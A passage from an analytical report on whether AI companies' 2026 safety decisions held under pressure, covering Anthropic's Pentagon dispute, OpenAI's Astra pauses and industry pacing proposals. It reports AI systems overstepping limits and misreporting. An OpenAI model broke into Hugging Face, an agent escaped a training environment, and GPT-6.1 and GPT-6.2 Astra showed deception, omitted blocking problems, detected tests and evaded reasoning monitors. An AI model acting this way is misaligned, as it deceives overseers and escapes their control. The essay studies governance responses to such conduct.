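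These scores measure what companies have written down, not what they do. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, scored 38%, higher than OpenAI, partly because it had promised annual outside audits and had a management committee for AI risks. Companies with less advanced models may find such promises easier to make because they face no pressure to break them. Google may have better controls than its framework describes, and OpenAI's score is little evidence of whether its committee would defy Altman. Still, a company that copied the best governance commitment on each point would score 75%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

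None of the 12 companies had promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, so all scored zero on that commitment. Unless the contracts for the auditors due by 31 December add that promise, a company could receive an alarming report from a careful auditor and keep it from the directors who would have to act on it.

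## Which safety decisions by AI companies have held under pressure?

In 2026 Anthropic refused a powerful customer's terms and withdrew a promise to pause, and OpenAI twice held back its most advanced work. As far as the public can tell, executives led most of these decisions, so the decisions are better evidence of how companies respond to outside pressure than of what happens when a board defies management.

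### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

In July 2025 Anthropic won a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department's secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to drop both limits.

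Amodei refused a day before the deadline, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept. He defended the limits by arguing that current AI systems were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a person involved, and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier if it ended the contract.

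The contract was small for a company of Anthropic's size. The greater danger came when the government responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which gave defence contractors a reason to drop Claude too. Anthropic told a court that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue that year. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the deadline, so the government had another supplier.

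Anthropic had much more support than OpenAI's directors did in 2023. Its staff did not revolt, and hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter backing its two limits. The courts protected it only partly, with one ruling for it and one against. When it filed its prospectus in October, eight months after the refusal, it was still contesting the designation and had not accepted the department's terms.

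Anthropic's refusal is the clearest example from 2026 of a company decision that held against a determined opponent. The limits already existed, so Anthropic could keep them by doing nothing. The government could stop buying from Anthropic and frighten other customers, but it couldn't hire away Anthropic's researchers, as Microsoft could have done with OpenAI's. The refusal was less effective at preventing the uses Anthropic objected to, because the department could still look for a supplier with looser terms.

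### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In the same week, Anthropic withdrew its 2023 promise to pause, a change that needed its board's approval. The pressure came from competitors, who would have carried on during a pause that could have lasted months or years. No customer or staff petition had demanded the change, and the company had not yet had to pause because of any model.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also argued that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones could set the pace, which might make the world less safe. It had hoped its earlier policy would encourage other companies and governments to adopt similar limits, but governments had moved slowly. The new policy still provides for a delay if Anthropic believes both that it is ahead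 of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

Critics replied that the promise had been valuable because it did not depend on rivals' actions. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told TIME that the change suggested methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with what models could do. He also worried that without fixed thresholds the danger might grow gradually, without any single moment that set off an alarm. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the withdrawn promise and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

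Anthropic's argument about rivals is reasonable, but the company could have made most of it in 2023, when it made the promise and already had competitors. It later learned that the promise had not persuaded enough others to follow. The case therefore looks much like time inconsistency. A promise meant to influence others is less useful to its maker once they have failed to respond, although the danger it was meant to prevent may be just as great.

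Making the change openly was better than keeping the old wording and ignoring it. But the new condition will probably require a delay much less often than the old one, because a company in a close race can always say that it isn't clearly in the lead, and Anthropic itself judges whether it is.

### OpenAI pauses training in August

In July 2026, one of OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI responded with its first large pause. It immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters on any task where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let the work resume one task at a time, under tighter controls.

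On the night of 6 August, OpenAI separately concluded that it could not rule out a "Critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks in Astra, a model that was still in development and had not been involved in the break-in. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as reaching that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

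News reports said OpenAI had paused a large training run because of this rating. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirms the pause but attributes it to a combination of the Hugging Face incident, the preliminary evidence about Astra and rapid progress in the company's research. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI did not formally judge that Astra had reached the Critical level until 1 September, in *Path to Astra*.

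Neither August post identifies the people who decided. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the board's safety committee oversees the result. The framework also requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing its work on Astra because of this rule. OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023, so nobody could easily claim it was invented to stop this model.

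OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays". It gave no figure for these, but estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Still, Fortune (2026) reported that the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record in mid-August. Researchers may have been running many small tests while the largest run waited, which OpenAI had said it would do. If so, the pause was less disruptive than a full halt would have been, and probably gave staff less reason to object. The company's posts mention no opposition from employees, investors or customers.

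OpenAI released the model, as GPT-6 Astra, about four weeks after its first warning. By then the company had become more certain that the model was dangerous, but its rule called for adequate safeguards and did not ban Critical models outright. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that most customers would get a restricted version and only a small group of testers could use the model's full abilities. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, used a more sceptical headline, writing that OpenAI had released the model "anyway".

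OpenAI kept its decision until the condition for ending it had been met only if its safeguards were good enough. Otherwise, it kept the decision in name only. OpenAI had promised to let government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model, but it still judged its own safeguards. It also said that it would restart its largest run only after it had "more evidence of alignment", without saying how much evidence would be enough or setting a date for a decision. Without a threshold, OpenAI has room for careful judgement, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had restarted too early.

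One of the new rules was much more exact. If OpenAI's monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe.

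Some of the safeguards lasted after the immediate crisis. In August, OpenAI required the new monitoring for all uses of Astra with tools, and for training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as its Sol models used tools. By November it was monitoring every internal use of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). This expansion suggests that OpenAI had not abandoned its decision, although the evidence comes from the company's own descriptions of its systems.

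### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company's researchers had raised the concerns that led to the delay. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that improvement against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, also reported that the model was more deceptive.

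The delay cost OpenAI some sales and gave its rivals time, but customers could still use the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. A director who supported the delay would have had to defend making customers wait weeks for an upgrade, rather than leaving OpenAI without its only advanced product. No organised opposition from staff or investors became public.

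OpenAI did not release the model it had withheld, so in that sense the decision held. It is less clear whether the company held the replacement to the same standard. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests it was more likely to leave out any mention of problems that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. According to Mowshowitz's review of the company's safety report, GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested, and was sometimes better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. A model that detects a test may behave better during it than afterwards, so good scores are less reassuring.

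Comparing GPT-6.2 with GPT-6.1 on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed would be most useful. Much better results would show that OpenAI had fixed the problem, while similar results would show that it had lowered its standard. Matching GPT-6 Astra is weaker evidence, because that model passed an earlier review and might not pass a stricter one.

OpenAI was also under pressure to be careful. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June the Trump administration had asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer. The same month, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models. OpenAI announced the GPT-6.1 delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington. The timing doesn't show that the safety concerns were insincere. But a company can more easily withhold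 a model when releasing it might anger the government, so we can't infer much from either of OpenAI's pauses about what it would do if the government wanted the model released.

### The September pledges

While OpenAI was restricting Astra, its leaders began calling for the whole industry to slow down. On 6 September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, urged "extreme caution". He warned that AI systems might soon improve themselves without human help, a process called recursive self-improvement. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reported that he expected companies to slow down voluntarily. Six days later, Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a slower pace.

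As with OpenAI's staff letter of 2023, each leader could make these statements more safely because the others were speaking too. But a chief executive who endorses a slowdown hasn't yet given anything up. Altman's promise to delay OpenAI's share sale was more concrete and easy to check, but it expired at the end of the year.

Even leaders who want a slowdown can have good reason not to start one. Suppose two companies would each gain 2 if both slowed down, compared with both carrying on. If only one slows down, it loses 9 and its rival gains 4. Each company does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, so both carry on and neither gains the 2.

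A promise to slow down if the rival does is not enough here, because a company that breaks it gets 4 instead of 2. If every breach were caught, a penalty of more than 2 would make the promise worth keeping. If inspectors caught only one breach in four, the penalty would have to be more than 8. But if each company feared the technology so much that a joint slowdown was worth 5 to it, neither would want to cheat. Each would then need only reliable evidence that the other had slowed down. Better measurements could therefore help even without a penalty, if the companies are as worried as their leaders say.

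Anthropic and OpenAI both offered measurements. In September Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three: how much AI research is done by AI itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also planned to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Around the same time, OpenAI said in a policy statement that it would work with other companies on voluntary standards, with or without government support. It also wanted international agreement on when and how development should slow or stop.

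In late November Pachocki proposed a shared yardstick called perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a passage of *N* pieces, each a word or part of a word, and let *pᵢ* be the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. Its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. One that always gives it 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, so lower is better. The quantity inside the brackets is called the loss, and researchers often use it instead. Companies can compare these figures only if they test their models on the same text and allow for differences in how they divide it into pieces.

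Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity figures, although they gave competitors a clearer idea of its progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for publishing them despite this real disadvantage and called perplexity a good candidate for a measure of intelligence. A METR employee he quotes was not sure it was the right basis for pacing, but thought it much better than computing power alone, because companies keep learning to get more out of the same computers.

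On 30 November, Altman and Brockman turned the idea into a proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that there were reasons both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

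Altman and Brockman argued that shared rules would stop careful companies from falling behind. As an example, they cited a pause in September, when OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment. They said this pause came "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

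Stephen Downes, a Canadian education researcher, was blunter in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), calling the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little unfair, since a rule can sensibly loosen when safeguards improve, and a fixed limit might soon be out of date. But the proposal as written would not prevent a company that wanted to release a valuable model from deciding that its safeguards had improved enough to allow it.

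Anthropic answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, who had defended the end of Anthropic's unilateral promise in February, published the company's own loss figures and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He agreed that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

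OpenAI's record supports that last objection. Loss measures a model before reinforcement learning begins, and the largest run OpenAI put on hold in August was a reinforcement learning run, so a cap on loss alone would not have stopped it. A company at the limit could keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning, the kind of training OpenAI had thought it needed to pause.

### What has become binding

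By 5 December the exchange had produced two published sets of figures but no agreed limit. Of the public commitments made since September, only the safety teams and auditors that companies promised under the White House Accord have near deadlines, and even those don't require anyone to slow down.

California's and the EU's laws are binding, but they predate the September statements and don't set a common pace. OpenAI (2026) distinguishes the practices it describes in its legal framework from internal ones that go beyond current law. If Not For Private Gain is right about what the legal framework leaves out, California probably couldn't have used its AI safety law to enforce the rule OpenAI cited when it slowed Astra. To its credit, OpenAI followed the rule anyway, at least for some weeks, but it could change the rule before the next such model without necessarily breaking that law.

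### When staff want more caution

Employees overturned the OpenAI board's decision in 2023, but they can also defend a safety decision or demand one. According to Constantin, OpenAI's November proposal built on earlier calls, among them a July 2026 appeal by 1,134 staff at companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. The appeal had more signatories than the letter that brought Altman back, though it drew on a much larger pool of people. The employees who supported Anthropic against the Pentagon asked their own companies to refuse business.

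OpenAI employees have also objected to political donations by Brockman, one of the company's executives. He and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports President Trump, and financed Leading the Future, which has opposed candidates who favour stricter AI laws. Some staff saw this as working against the regulation that OpenAI said it wanted. Brockman told WIRED in early 2026 that his donations served OpenAI's mission. The dispute involved the couple's own money and no board decision, but like many safety decisions, it concerned whether a company's leaders will accept limits on themselves.

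Employees who want more caution face the coordination problem described earlier, but have less incentive to overcome it. Staff who signed the 2023 letter were helping to rescue a share sale, while those who ask for a slowdown may be reducing the value of their own shares. A board therefore has more reason to believe employees who ask for a slowdown, but fewer may be willing to do so.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may have made speaking out seem riskier. The company announced on 9 October that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". A company does have to protect such information, because a leaked description of how a model attacks computers, for example, could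 be dangerous.

The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's statements to staff about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

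Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to give an evaluator information it needs. Outsiders can't tell how much of each is true without seeing the investigation and the messages. OpenAI's release of its perplexity figures the following month counts against the idea that it was cutting itself off from outside scrutiny. The METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for publishing "an absolutely incredible amount of data". But OpenAI chose what to publish, and a researcher speaking freely to an evaluator might reveal something the company would rather not discuss.

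For a board, the effect on other employees may matter more than who was right. In the earlier coordination model, staff who believe the researchers' account will now put a higher value on *L*, the possible loss from speaking out. Those who believe the company's account might simply be more careful with documents, but some may also avoid borderline conversations with outsiders. In either case, directors could learn about a problem later than they otherwise would. A board could reduce this risk by having someone outside management review any dismissal of a safety researcher, and by telling staff in writing what they may share with evaluators.

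### What separates these decisions

| Decision | Likely loss | Was a replacement near? | Reasons | Support from staff and law | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's refusal of Pentagon terms | One contract, and possibly billions from other customers | Other customers remained | Two named uses, with a reason for each | No staff revolt; mixed court rulings | Held |
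| Anthropic's promise to pause | Open-ended, if it ever had to pause | No | Rivals would carry on | The board could change the policy | Withdrawn before use |
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks for some training, longer for the largest run | Smaller experiments continued | A security breach and a published threshold | No known revolt; an internal policy required safeguards | GPT-6 Astra released with restrictions after about four weeks |
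| OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra | Some sales of an upgrade | Yes, GPT-6.2 within about two months | Unauthorised behaviour, with few public details | Researchers raised the concerns; the safety committee can halt releases | That model stayed withheld |

Decisions tended to hold when the loss was smaller and shorter. OpenAI gave up weeks of work on products it still expected to sell, while Anthropic's old promise could have required it to pause indefinitely. The Pentagon dispute is a partial exception, because Anthropic faced a large possible loss for months. But its other business was growing so fast that it could afford to lose one customer, even a very powerful one.

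OpenAI's decisions were also easier to keep because a replacement model was coming soon. This gave staff a new version to work on, investors a product to expect and customers a reason to stay. But a replacement could weaken a safety decision if managers released a similar model under a new version number before solving the original problem. A board that withholds a model should therefore apply the same release conditions to any successor with the same dangerous behaviour.

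Giving specific reasons probably helped in the Pentagon dispute, because supporters could repeat the two limits and explain them in a sentence. Jain's public explanation for delaying GPT-6.1 was much vaguer, but that decision also held. As with the Federal Reserve under Volcker, people may not demand detailed reasons when a decision does them little harm or they have no good way to overturn it.

Staff support may be the largest difference from 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman without preparing the staff. The concerns about GPT-6.1 came from OpenAI's researchers. Legal protection explains less. Anthropic kept its refusal even after losing an appeal, and the August pause relied on a policy that OpenAI had written itself. The law might matter more if a company's leaders wanted a release and only a committee opposed it, but none of these four cases is known to have involved that conflict.

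Most of the evidence is also very recent. By 5 December, GPT-6.1 had been withheld for less than ten weeks, and no one outside OpenAI has shown what it would have cost to withhold it for a year. The Pentagon refusal had lasted about nine months. Market Basket's first board gave way in 2014 after holding out for two months, so a decision that lasts a few weeks can still be reversed.

The public is also more likely to hear about decisions that held. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all safety decisions hold, and that companies reveal 90% of those but only 10% of the ones they abandon. Then 90% of the decisions the public hears about would be ones that held. A company has good reason to announce that it paused a model, and little reason to announce that its executives talked a committee out of doing so. Kolter described his committee's two requests for delays when he testified in a lawsuit.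 If the committee had made a third request and dropped it after a phone call, outsiders might never have found out.
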